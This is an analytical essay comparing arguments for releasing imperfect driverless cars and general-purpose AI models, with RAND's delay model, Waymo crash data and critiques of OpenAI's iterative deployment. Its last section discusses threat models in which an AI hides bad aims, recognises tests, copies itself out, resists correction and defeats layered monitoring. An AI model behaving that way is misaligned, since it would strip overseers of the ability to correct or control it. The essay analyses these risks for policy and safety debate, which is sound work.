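# Releasing imperfect AI: what the debate over early deployment of driverless cars does and does not show

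## The two arguments for releasing imperfect systems

Companies release both driverless cars and general-purpose AI models while they still make mistakes. A driverless car's software does all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can be used for many tasks that its developer did not specify. In both fields, serious people argue that waiting for a near-perfect system does more harm than releasing an imperfect one, and some writers on AI have compared the two technologies directly. But the two arguments have different premises and favour different kinds of release.

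### What a driverless car is

Many cars on sale can steer and brake themselves on some roads while the driver stays responsible. Such a car is not an automated vehicle, because its safety still depends on a human paying attention. Engineers mark the difference with a scale of automation levels from the standards body SAE International. According to FAME's European glossary entry *Level 4* (2025), a Level 4 system does the whole driving task and handles its own failures, "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene".

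Level 4 applies only inside an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. The domain can be narrow. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a single neighbourhood in good weather. A Level 4 car should not drive itself outside its domain, so the domain limits where the system can do harm. The domain also determines which human drivers make a fair comparison, since a car that never uses freeways should be compared with people driving on city streets.

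Companies usually begin testing with a trained safety driver on board, who can catch the software's errors before they cause crashes, so those miles are weak evidence of how the car would do alone. Rider-only miles, which a car drives with no human driver in it, are more informative. In the Waymo ride-hailing service that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues examined in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, nobody was driving remotely either. Waymo counted 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

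### What general-purpose AI is and how it reaches people

A general-purpose model has no such list of roads. Developers train it on very large collections of text, images or other data. Training produces a set of numerical parameters, called weights, and the same weights can be used to draft a contract, debug a program or explain a blood test. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached.

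Most people use these models through a hosted service. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and the user types into an app or sends requests from another program. The developer can watch for misuse and change the model for everyone at once.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a memory and access to files. It often runs on the same hosted model as a chatbot, but the user may let it act through their own accounts, so its mistakes can include sent emails and deleted folders as well as wrong sentences.

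The remaining route is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download, copy and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model more easily than from a hosted one, and that the developer cannot recall the copies.

Because the models are general, people assess their safety differently. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineers judge a system by where and how it will be used. They give the example of a humanoid robot, which needs different protections in a care home, where it might grip a frail person too hard, than in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, mostly test what a model can do, regardless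 of how people later use it.

### The vehicle argument

The case for early driverless cars is a net-benefit argument: a claim that people should release an imperfect system if it prevents more harm than it causes, compared with waiting. Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, gave the short version in 2016: "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." The research institute behind RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) later put numbers on the idea. Written out, the argument runs:

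1. Human driving kills a known number of people.
2. Over the same distance, on the same kind of road, the automated vehicle kills and injures fewer.
3. While regulators or companies hold the vehicle back, people drive those miles themselves, and the extra deaths and injuries are the price of the delay.
4. Driving on public roads improves the software, so an early start also brings the safer later versions sooner.

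The conclusion is that driverless cars should go on the road once they are somewhat safer than human drivers.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimated 36,640 U.S. traffic deaths for 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles travelled. That is down from 41,025 in 2023 and 39,254 in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, so a driverless car has to beat a safety record that is improving.

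The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which only evidence about a particular system can establish. Advocates often cite the share of crashes that human error causes, which RAND puts at more than 90 percent. That figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not that software would achieve it, because a program that never drinks or gets tired can still misread a junction. A direct comparison needs a human benchmark, the rate at which human drivers crash on comparable roads. On Waymo's own figures, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million rider-only miles, against a benchmark of 3.77. That is a large difference in injury crashes, but deaths are too rare for a confident comparison. At the national death rate, human drivers covering 271.3 million miles would have killed about three people. So the argument, as usually stated, starts from deaths but relies on evidence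 about injuries.

The phrase "safer than human drivers" is also imprecise. The average human record includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, so a car could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive adult. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. They use a comparison that sounds stricter, requiring a system to match or exceed a *competent* human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A net-benefit argument only requires a car to beat the average, provided that the people who switch to driverless cars are about as dangerous at the wheel as everyone else.

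The third premise is arithmetic. If human drivers kill *h* people per mile, automated vehicles kill *a* people per mile, and *M* miles move from one to the other, then the number of lives saved is

$$M \times (h - a).$$

If a tenth of all American driving moved to cars only 10 percent safer than average, roughly 366 fewer people would die in a year, based on the 2025 toll (36,640 × 0.1 × 0.1). Americans drive so many miles that even a small safety advantage would save many lives, which is why advocates don't want to wait for a big one. The estimate assumes that each automated mile replaces a human-driven one. If people take cheap driverless rides instead of trains, or for trips they would otherwise have skipped, some of the reduction in deaths disappears.

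If a car is already safer than human drivers, premises 1 to 3 justify releasing it even if its software never improves, and premise 4 only strengthens the case. If the car is more dangerous than human drivers, the case would rest on premise 4 alone, and the argument would become a proposal to accept extra deaths now in return for fewer later. That is much harder to ask of other road users, who have not volunteered. Even for a car that is already safer, Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers behind the RAND work, favoured a threshold somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", arguing that public anger over one crash could stop the whole industry.

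### The AI argument

AI developers call their approach iterative deployment: releasing successive models and using what they learn from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adopts it as a principle. In the same form as the argument about cars, it goes:

1. Models bring benefits now, so holding them back has a cost.
2. Tests before release miss failures that real use reveals.
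3. People and institutions adapt better to gradual change than to a sudden jump.

The conclusion is that releasing models step by step teaches developers, and everyone else, how to make later models safe.

The first premise resembles its counterpart for cars, except that the benefits are mostly of a different kind. Bengio and colleagues mention uses in healthcare, research and education, and cite studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30 percent faster. These gains are real, but they are mainly in time and output, whereas the harms that worry the same writers include fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons. For cars, we can subtract the crashes caused from the crashes avoided, but to weigh faster programming against fraud, somebody first has to decide how many hours saved are worth one successful fraud.

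The second premise has the best support. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. They add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes a good result harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that developers should pair testing with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause a model or roll it back.

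But if this premise is right and tests miss failures, a developer who releases a model does not fully know what it is releasing. Doubt about the safety of driverless cars weakens the case for releasing them, because it is doubt about premise 2 of that argument. For AI models, the same sort of doubt is part of the case for release, since the developer hopes to resolve it through use. Whether that is reasonable depends on how bad the undiscovered failures could be, which none of the three premises covers.

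Whether change is gradual depends on the time between releases as well as the size of each step. Schools can adjust to a model that writes essays, and banks to one that clones voices, if they have time to see the effects before a stronger model arrives. Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities are advancing quickly while evidence about their effects on society comes in slowly. So even a series of modest releases could feel like a jump to the people who have to adapt.

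The conclusion also depends on lessons from one model holding for the next, a premise that advocates tend to leave unstated. OpenAI is fairly candid about this, calling insights from earlier models useful but not definitive.

### Harm avoided now and lessons for later

Both arguments appeal to present benefits and to learning, but the vehicle argument depends much less on learning. A driverless car that is safer than human drivers would save lives from its first day on the road even if it never improved. If releasing an AI model taught nobody anything, its present usefulness might well be enough to justify selling it, but that would not be an argument that release makes AI *safer*.

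The arguments also differ when a system turns out worse than expected. The case for putting a driverless car on the road fails if the car proves more dangerous than human drivers. But if a model shows an unexpected fault, an advocate of iterative deployment can say that the release worked as intended, because the developer found the fault while models were still relatively weak. This reply has some merit, but it makes failures much weaker evidence against early release in AI than on the roads. It also means that somebody has to say in advance which failures would be too harmful to risk for the sake of learning from them. OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and suggests that it might then restrict them to controlled settings or trusted users.

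The two arguments also differ over scale. Every mile that moves to a safer car prevents a little more harm, so the vehicle argument favours putting many cars on many roads quickly. Learning does not increase so simply with scale. A few thousand closely watched users may reveal most of the faults that a hundred million would, although rare faults and effects on society at large take more users to detect. By itself, then, the learning argument supports a release only as large as the learning requires. Developers who go straight to a worldwide launch are relying on present benefits and on society's need to adapt, and those premises should have to justify the scale of the launch.

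### Three conditions behind the vehicle argument

The argument for early driverless cars sounds like common sense partly because roads supply three conditions that its advocates rarely need to mention.

- A measurable baseline is a known rate of harm without the new system, in the same units and under the same conditions as the harm the system causes.
- Bounded harm means that one failure, or one fault repeated across many copies, can do only limited damage before someone stops it.
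- Reversibility means that people can withdraw the system and so end the harm it is causing, even though they cannot repair all the harm already done.

It is easiest to see what the conditions do by supposing that a regulator gets it wrong. The regulator approves a car that is in fact more dangerous than human drivers. The fleet drives *m* miles a month, and *t* months pass before anyone withdraws it. The expected number of extra deaths is

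$$(a - h) \times m \times t.$$

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month in cars 50 percent more deadly than the American average, and the regulator needs six months to act. The expected number of extra deaths in that time is about a third of one. Deaths alone would not reveal the problem that quickly. But if the cars were also 50 percent worse on injuries, the difference would be hard to miss, because they would have about 339 injury crashes over those 60 million miles, while human drivers would have about 226 at Waymo's benchmark rate.

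The baseline supplies *h*. To estimate it, Waymo starts from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also corrects for the 32 percent that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Researchers can dispute any of these steps, but they would be disagreeing about the size of the baseline, not whether there is one. The nearest equivalent in AI policy is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it.

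*a* can stand for the danger only because the harm is bounded. An average over past crashes is a decent guide to future ones only if no single event could outweigh all the others together. An ordinary crash injures only people in or near the vehicles involved. But all the cars in a fleet run the same software, so they could fail in the same way at the same time, which McDermid and colleagues describe as common mode failure. Such a failure could be much worse than any one driver's mistake, though the number of cars on the road and the limits of the operational design domain still bound the harm.

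Reversibility keeps *t* short. An operator can take its cars off the road or restore an earlier version of the software, and passengers can go back to driving themselves. The new UN rules require manufacturers to record safety data and to keep monitoring performance after deployment, but this helps only if somebody can act on a bad result. If nobody could withdraw the cars, even a slight misjudgment of *a* would add deaths for as long as they ran.

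## Models of delay: how the case for early driverless cars is calculated

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a November 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, turned the argument about driverless cars into a calculation. The cars were still test vehicles then, and their crash record was far too short to settle the argument. Kalra and Groves therefore used a model to estimate how many people would die on American roads under different rules for allowing the cars into use.

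### The policies and the scenarios

Kalra and Groves compared a permissive rule with two stricter ones. The permissive rule, Improve10, allows consumers to use automated vehicles once the vehicles are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. Improve75 and Improve90 make consumers wait until the vehicles are 75 or 90 percent safer, which is roughly what people mean by "nearly perfect".

To compare the rules, the researchers needed a picture of American driving over several decades. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user of the model has to supply:

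- how fast total driving would grow without automated vehicles, and how the safety of ordinary cars would change;
- when automated vehicles arrive, and how much of the driving they eventually take over;
- whether they lead people to travel more;
- how safe they are at first, and how fast they improve;
- whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have to the newer, safer version.

The model first uses the inputs for driving and for ordinary cars to calculate the number of deaths each year in a future without automation. For the future with automation, the adoption input splits each year's miles between people and software, and the travel input adds any extra trips. The model then applies a separate death rate to each group of miles. If owners can upgrade, old automated vehicles get the new rate too. The lives saved each year are the deaths without automation minus the deaths with it,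 and the user adds up the years.

The researchers called the model's inputs "deeply uncertain" and, rather than predict them, ran 500 scenarios with different combinations of them. A result that holds in all 500 scenarios holds across the range of futures the researchers chose to examine, but that doesn't make it certain or give it a known probability.

### What RAND found

In the short term, the permissive rule, Improve10, saved more lives than the stricter ones in "nearly all conditions", according to the passages of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). In the long term, it saved more lives under every combination the researchers tried, and in many cases the difference was more than half a million. They estimated that Improve10 would save thousands of lives over the first 15 years and possibly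 hundreds of thousands over 30.

At best, waiting did about as well as early deployment in the long term. Even that required the cars to improve quickly without widespread use, which RAND judged implausible.

One pair of scenarios shows where such large numbers come from. In the first, consumers can buy cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 percent of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more and adopt them faster, so the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. By RAND's figures, the 20-year delay results in about 520,000 more deaths.

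RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND says that neither he nor those companies influenced the report. Readers can test the results themselves by changing the main assumptions in an interactive version that RAND published.

### The cost of delay as a formula

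The core of the calculation fits on one line:

$$\text{lives lost to delay per year} = B \times s \times i$$

Here *B* is the baseline, the number of people who die on the roads each year without automated vehicles, *s* is the share of driving that automated vehicles would replace, and *i* is the safety improvement, the fraction by which deaths fall on those miles. This is a more convenient form of the earlier expression *M* × (*h* − *a*), since *B* × *s* is the number of people who would have died on those miles with human drivers.

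Take a baseline of 40,000 deaths. That is a round number between the 2025 toll and the 42,514 that IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, gives for 2022. Suppose automated vehicles would replace 10 percent of driving and are 10 percent safer. Human drivers would kill 4,000 people over those miles and the automated vehicles would kill 3,600, so each year of delay costs

$$40{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 = 400 \text{ lives.}$$

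The formula can also be used to check other people's claims. IBTimes UK's *Afraid of self-driving cars crashing?* said that cars only 10 percent safer could save 3,000 lives a year "right now". About 37,500 Americans died on the roads in 2016, so a 10 percent improvement would save 3,000 lives a year only if automated vehicles did about 80 percent of all driving. In RAND's early-release scenario, they don't reach that share until 2060.

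A higher estimate came from John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, who predicted that automated vehicles would cut road deaths worldwide by 1.25 million a year (Bailey and Erickson, *Selling AI*, 2019). That was roughly the total number of road deaths worldwide at the time, so his prediction requires both *s* and *i* to be 100 percent in every country. Bailey and Erickson point out that engineers were designing the cars for places with clear lane markings and traffic lights, while many roads in India had neither good surfaces nor markings.

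### If the car turns out to be worse

Suppose the car is 10 percent *more* dangerous than human drivers. The improvement becomes −0.10 and the answer −400, so each year of delay saves 400 lives. This possibility was a concern in 2017. TTNews' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* reports that Harvey Rosenfield, the founder of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, called the promised safety gains speculative and warned of new risks while automated and ordinary cars shared the road.

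The gain and the loss are the same size, so a regulator who could never reverse the decision would need to think the car more likely than not to be safer. Being able to withdraw it changes the odds enormously. Suppose the regulator notices a bad car and removes it within six months, at a cost of 200 lives, but leaves a good car on the road for ten years, which saves 4,000. On average, release now saves lives even if there is only a one-in-twenty chance that the car is safer than human drivers:

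$$0.05 \times 4{,}000 - 0.95 \times 200 = 10.$$

The example shows how much of the case for early release can depend on being able to reverse the decision. Its odds would be unacceptable for a real road system, and it is artificial because a new fleet wouldn't start with a tenth of all American driving.

The average also hides the fact that, in nineteen cases out of twenty, this regulator would expose people to a worse car for a benefit that never arrives. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, object to a similar trade across time, in which today's road users bear extra risk so that tomorrow's will be safer. They call this ethically controversial and ask how far to discount future benefits that may never come. Improve10 avoids the worst version of the problem because it requires the car to be safer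 than the average driver from the start, but a regulator still has to know that the car meets this standard.

### Where the saved lives come from

A rough reconstruction of RAND's two scenarios suggests that the small initial advantage is not what saves the lives, although the phrase "10 percent safer" gives that impression. The figures below come from applying the formula year by year, assuming 40,000 baseline deaths a year, linear adoption and improvement, and software upgrades that reach every automated vehicle.

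| Path | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10 percent safer, rising to 90 percent by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2020, no improvement until 2040, then 90 percent safer | 736,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90 percent safer | 432,000 |
| Release in 2020, never better than 10 percent safer | 96,000 |

RAND's totals are higher, partly because its scenarios include growing demand for travel, but in both versions releasing early saves almost twice as many lives as waiting.

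The imperfect car itself saves very few of those lives. In the second row, the cars stay only 10 percent safer for 20 years and save about 16,000 people in that time. The big gain comes afterwards, because by 2040 automated vehicles already do two-fifths of the driving and an upgrade makes all of them 90 percent safer at once. Under the waiting policy, people are only starting to buy them by then. Most of the benefit of early release in this example therefore comes from starting adoption sooner. Faster learning saves about another 100,000 lives, which is the difference between the first row and the second.

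The head start therefore depends on the upgrades. If the early cars lacked the sensors or computing power for better software, many would stay at the old level of safety until their owners replaced them. If the cars stopped improving altogether, as in the last row, early release would still be better than having no automated vehicles, but far worse than waiting for good ones. So a safer car can be worth having on the road even if it never improves, but releasing it early is better than waiting only if it, or a successor, gets better.

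In 2017, RAND thought that improvement would take a lot of use. According to CBS News' *Study*, the researchers thought that companies couldn't learn as much from small test fleets as from thousands of cars giving rides without test drivers. Waymo's later record makes this less obvious. On its own figures, its cars have had about 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, after driving less than a hundredth of one percent of the distance that Americans cover in a single year. That result covers injuries rather than deaths, in a handful of cities, and the cars did need public roads to achieve it. But it closely resembles the large improvement before widespread use that RAND thought implausible. It weakens the case for selling an only slightly safer car everywhere, and strengthens the case for releasing a small fleet early and expanding it as the evidence comes in, an option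 that RAND's policies don't describe.

### What the calculation assumes

Behind the formula are five assumptions, none of them unreasonable for road traffic.

- One death counts the same as another, so researchers can add them up.
- Crashes are largely independent of each other, so an average rate describes the danger well.
- Researchers know the human baseline for the same kind of driving.
- Engineers can fix the faults that appear, and the fixes reach the cars.
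- No single crash, however bad, ends the exercise.

Critics have most often objected to combining all deaths into a single total. Noah Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports an argument by Patrick Lin that a fall in total deaths could still be unethical if it came at one group's expense, for example if fewer people died in cars but more on bicycles. Elsewhere Goodall gives the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which people may still reject despite the net saving of 900 lives. Koopman and Widen have a harsher hypothetical, in which total deaths halve but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

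RAND's formula counts all of these as successes. A defender could fairly reply that every policy that saves lives shifts some risk, and that the 1,000 occupants matter too. The total is important, but so is who makes it up. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles took the stricter view that no category of road user should face more harm than before. A regulator could apply that test with the same crash data by running the formula separately for pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars.

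An accurate baseline matters more for a 10 percent threshold than for a 90 percent one. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. Weather, the age of the car and the age of the driver also matter. An error in adjusting for any of these could easily exceed a 10 percent advantage. They also imagine a fleet that has 10 percent fewer deaths only because its cars have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The software in that fleet drives worse than a person would in the same car, yet the fleet passes RAND's test. The fleet would still save lives compared with what was there before, but giving human drivers the same brakes would save more.

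When the report came out, Kalra acknowledged that measurement was a problem: "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety." Proving that driverless cars cause slightly fewer deaths than human drivers takes an enormous number of miles. Regulators could therefore have written the Improve10 rule in 2017, but they couldn't have applied it because they had no way to determine whether a car met it.

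The yearly total is more predictable if the deaths are independent events. In the 40,000-death example, the automated vehicles kill 3,600 people a year. If those deaths were independent, chance alone would typically move the number by about 60, the square root of 3,600. But cars that share software can fail together. Koopman and Widen list a defective update, a power cut that takes out traffic signals, and an overloaded mobile network as events that could affect hundreds of cars at once. One fault that killed 400 people before anyone withdrew it would cancel the year's benefit. RAND also left hacking out of its model, although Groves said the cars would need very strong safeguards against it.

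### Slow adoption, other remedies and public anger

Some objections concern the inputs rather than the form of the calculation. Joyce Pressley, an injury researcher at Columbia University, said in NBC News' *There May Be One Million Reasons Self-Driving Cars Make Sense* that the projected number of lives saved was too high, because Americans take decades to replace their cars. She may well be right about the totals. But slower adoption shrinks the benefit under every policy, and a slow spread is, if anything, a reason to start sooner.

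Bailey and Erickson object that advocates write as if only driverless cars could reduce road deaths. Seat belts, airbags, roundabouts, lower speed limits and laws against drunk driving have all helped. Minnesota adopted a "Safe System" approach, which designs roads on the assumption that drivers will make mistakes, and its road deaths fell by 40 percent over ten years. Kalra and Groves allow for such gains by including the safety of ordinary cars as an input to their model. This input matters at the 10 percent threshold, because American road deaths fell by nearly 11 percent between 2023 and 2025. If people drove about as far in both years, a car that was 10 percent safer than the drivers of 2023, and hadn't improved since, would be no safer than the drivers of 2025.

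For a regulator deciding whether to admit a particular car, this is only a reason to keep the baseline up to date. Bailey and Erickson worry more about the argument's effect on public debate, where the promise of automated vehicles can draw attention away from remedies that already work. The formula can't address that worry because it compares early automation only with later automation.

Of the objections, Kalra and Groves took public backlash most seriously, and it led Kalra to favour a higher threshold. Groves told TTNews that the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". But the model's user sets the pace of adoption by hand, so a crash slows adoption only if the user decides it should. The researchers instead addressed backlash in their conclusions, where they wrote that a threshold just above the average driver "may be too permissive given social expectations".

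The reconstruction above gives a rough idea of how much a backlash would matter. Suppose that cars go on sale in 2020, a crash in 2025 drives them off the roads for 20 years, and near-perfect cars go on sale in 2045, spreading from zero as quickly as in the waiting scenario. Early release would then save about 303,000 lives by 2070, against 432,000 for waiting until 2040. So a backlash of the kind Groves described would reverse RAND's result. But with these numbers, early release still saves more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash is above about three in four. That threshold assumes that waiting carries no such risk, which favors waiting.

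A three-in-four chance is perhaps not entirely far-fetched for a car that is barely better than average. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would take something like a hundredfold improvement. These figures are weak evidence about an actual backlash, because what people tell researchers can differ from what they do when offered a cheap ride. They do suggest that the risk is highest close to the 10 percent threshold, which is a good reason to ask for a wider margin or begin with a small fleet, but a much weaker reason to wait for 90 percent.

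### The same terms for a general-purpose model

Applying the formula to a general-purpose AI model would require a number for each term. The table uses advice about medical symptoms as an example because people already give such advice.

| Term | Driverless cars | A general-purpose model giving medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| *B*, the baseline | Road deaths a year without automated vehicles | Patients harmed each year by bad advice, or by getting none, without the model |
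| *s*, the share replaced | Share of miles that move from people to software | Share of those cases in which patients rely on the model instead |
| *i*, the improvement | Percentage fall in deaths per mile | Percentage fall in harm per case, for comparable patients |

Each of these is imaginable, though none is as easy to count as a road death. The share is harder to estimate than it looks, because people ask a model many questions they would never have taken to a doctor. Like the extra trips that cheap driverless rides encourage, these uses may do good or harm without replacing anything.

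The result would also cover only medical advice. A mile on a city street is a reasonable unit of exposure for a car, but a general-purpose model has no single equivalent, because an hour of debugging and an hour of medical questions carry different risks. A developer would need a separate baseline, share and improvement for each use, and then a way to add patients harmed to money lost.

The formula doesn't fit fraud because it assumes a fixed amount of work that somebody would otherwise do less safely. A model that writes convincing messages for a criminal may lead to more attempts by making each one cheaper, or help more of them succeed by making them more persuasive. The quantity to estimate is the marginal risk of the release, here the number of additional successful frauds, which should be weighed against whatever benefit the medical calculation shows.

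## Theory for AI: learning from release and the risk of irreversible harm

RAND could leave catastrophe out of its formula because no car crash, however bad, ends driving. Nobody can safely assume that AI failures are limited in the same way. OpenAI's case for releasing models early depends on a claim about how AI develops, and much of the criticism is directed at that claim.

### OpenAI's case for release

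OpenAI used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as arriving in one jump from solving toy problems to changing the world. If AGI does arrive that way, developers can learn little about it from earlier systems. They can only practise for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI says this is why it held back GPT-2, a text-writing model, in 2019 over fears of malicious use.

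OpenAI now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, the current model is a fair guide to the next one, and the way to make the next one safe is to watch how people use and misuse the current one. On this view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI claims three benefits for release: present usefulness, learning, and time for society to adapt. The first would remain even if progress came in jumps, but the other two might not. If the next model differs in kind, lessons about misuse of the current one are much less useful, and society gains little from having adapted to it.

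OpenAI concedes that some future models may be too risky for an ordinary release. This is a large concession, since the possible failures it lists extend to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It might release only the tools or technologies that such a model had developed and withhold the model itself. But OpenAI can't work out from a belief in continuous progress when ordinary releases should stop.

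### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, thinks the company has its own history wrong. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, gave a few news outlets a limited demo and withheld the full version. Critics called its fears overblown or a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. Brundage says that this was iterative deployment, with OpenAI sharing lessons at each step, and that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump.

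His main worry is that the new account puts the burden of proof on those who raise concerns, treating them as alarmist unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping". OpenAI's own premises show the problem with such a rule. If tests miss dangers that appear only in use, developers will often lack strong evidence of danger for the very models they ought to hold back.

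OpenAI doesn't state any such rule, and in the same post it says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Brundage was objecting to the lesson readers would draw from the GPT-2 story. His account of the history seems stronger, since a staged release is roughly what OpenAI now recommends.

GPT-2 proved harmless, but that doesn't show that releasing it cautiously was a mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, recalls that critics wanted the full model at once, with open weights, when nobody understood what its effects would be. He writes that the purpose of going slowly was to find that out "while still being able to turn the damn thing off".

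### Three assumptions under the argument

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that releasing models is helpful on balance for now, given proper precautions. But he disputes the assumptions that AI will remain a tool that people direct, that the economy will stay recognisable, and that progress will involve no abrupt phase changes.

On the first, he expects competition to push people out of decision-making. A firm that has a person approve every step will lose business to one that doesn't, so companies will hand more and more authority to AI, even if every model does what its users ask. Iterative deployment is poorly suited to catching this, because developers watch for faulty models and here there would be none to roll back.

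Mowshowitz's standard for a recognisable economy is fairly undemanding, requiring that savings keep their value and that people can still get the basics of life. OpenAI assumes such an economy when it hopes that society will adapt, because adapting requires working institutions.

His argument about phase changes bears most directly on learning. He thinks several past models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, could plausibly count as phase changes. He most fears a change in which existing safety methods stop working just as models become capable enough to make that failure dangerous. He expects both to happen at the same time because greater capability would be a cause of each.

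The risk of harm can jump even if the measured abilities of models mostly rise smoothly, as a defender of OpenAI could argue they do. Suppose an AI agent must get 100 steps right in a row to break into a bank's network. If it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, it completes all 100 about once in 170 attempts. At 99 percent per step it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9 percent, about nine times in ten. Tests of single steps would show only slight progress over that range, even though the agent had gone from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

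The key factor is therefore how much the consequences change from one release to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Releases can also widen the gap between models. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" that brought a rush of money and attention into AI. If a release speeds up development of the next model, developers have less time to apply what they learned from the release.

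### When a lesson carries over

Experience with one model can protect people from the next only if failures appear early, where someone can see them, and people survive them.

Both weak and strong chatbots can invent references or flatter their users, so what developers learn about these faults from early models has a good chance of applying to later ones. But some failures require a certain level of ability, and their absence in a weaker model is almost no evidence about a stronger one. For example, developers can't learn what happens when a model is able to copy itself out of their computers by studying one that lacks that ability.

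Release also exposes some faults more readily than others. Millions of users are very good at finding faults that annoy them, but much worse at finding a subtle flaw in code they asked a model to write because they couldn't write it themselves. Hidden faults are even harder to find when a model can recognise a test.

Surviving past releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Suppose developers make 20 releases without a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, that record would rule out only a risk above roughly 14 percent per release, at 95 percent confidence, since 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05. That still leaves room for a high risk of catastrophe, and the limit may be too low for the twenty-first model, which will be more capable than the others. The record is also biased, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no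 one to observe it.

Experience is still useful, but developers can learn a great deal from it about common, noticeable, repairable faults while learning very little about the faults that would matter most.

### The view that there may be no second attempt

The most pessimistic critics think this gap is fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they regard disaster as almost certain. People who are less certain can still take the underlying argument seriously. Its best form is roughly as follows.

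1. While people can still correct an AI system, its good behaviour may reflect good aims, or only the lack of any opportunity to get away with bad ones.
2. At some level of capability, a system could resist every correction that people might attempt.
3. The first system past that level is therefore the first real test of its aims under those conditions.
4. If it fails, nobody is in a position to fix the fault and try again.

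Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by breaking many of them in tests. With AI, they could do this with weaker systems, but not with the first one capable of irreversible harm. The argument applies even if progress is gradual, because some model would still be the first to reach that level, and its developer may not know in advance where that level is. Mowshowitz similarly finds uncertainty a strange reason to deploy a system when the developer can't undo the deployment, or when the system might be powerful enough to stop the developer from undoing it.

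One reply is that models don't gain every ability at once, so some system would probably try to evade control clumsily and fail before another succeeded. That seems reasonable, and it is the strongest argument for learning from weaker models. But it depends on models trying to evade control before they are able to hide the attempt, and on developers noticing these near misses and treating them as warnings.

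OpenAI's reply is to stack safeguards, so that harm occurs only if every layer fails. If four layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases when the failures are independent, but once in ten when whatever defeats one layer also defeats the rest. Mowshowitz expects something closer to the second case with very capable models, since the skills that get a model past a safety test would also help it past monitoring. He would count the extra layers as "maybe one effective 'reroll' at most rather than four". He thinks the layers help more against misuse by people, or against odd failures with no intent behind them.

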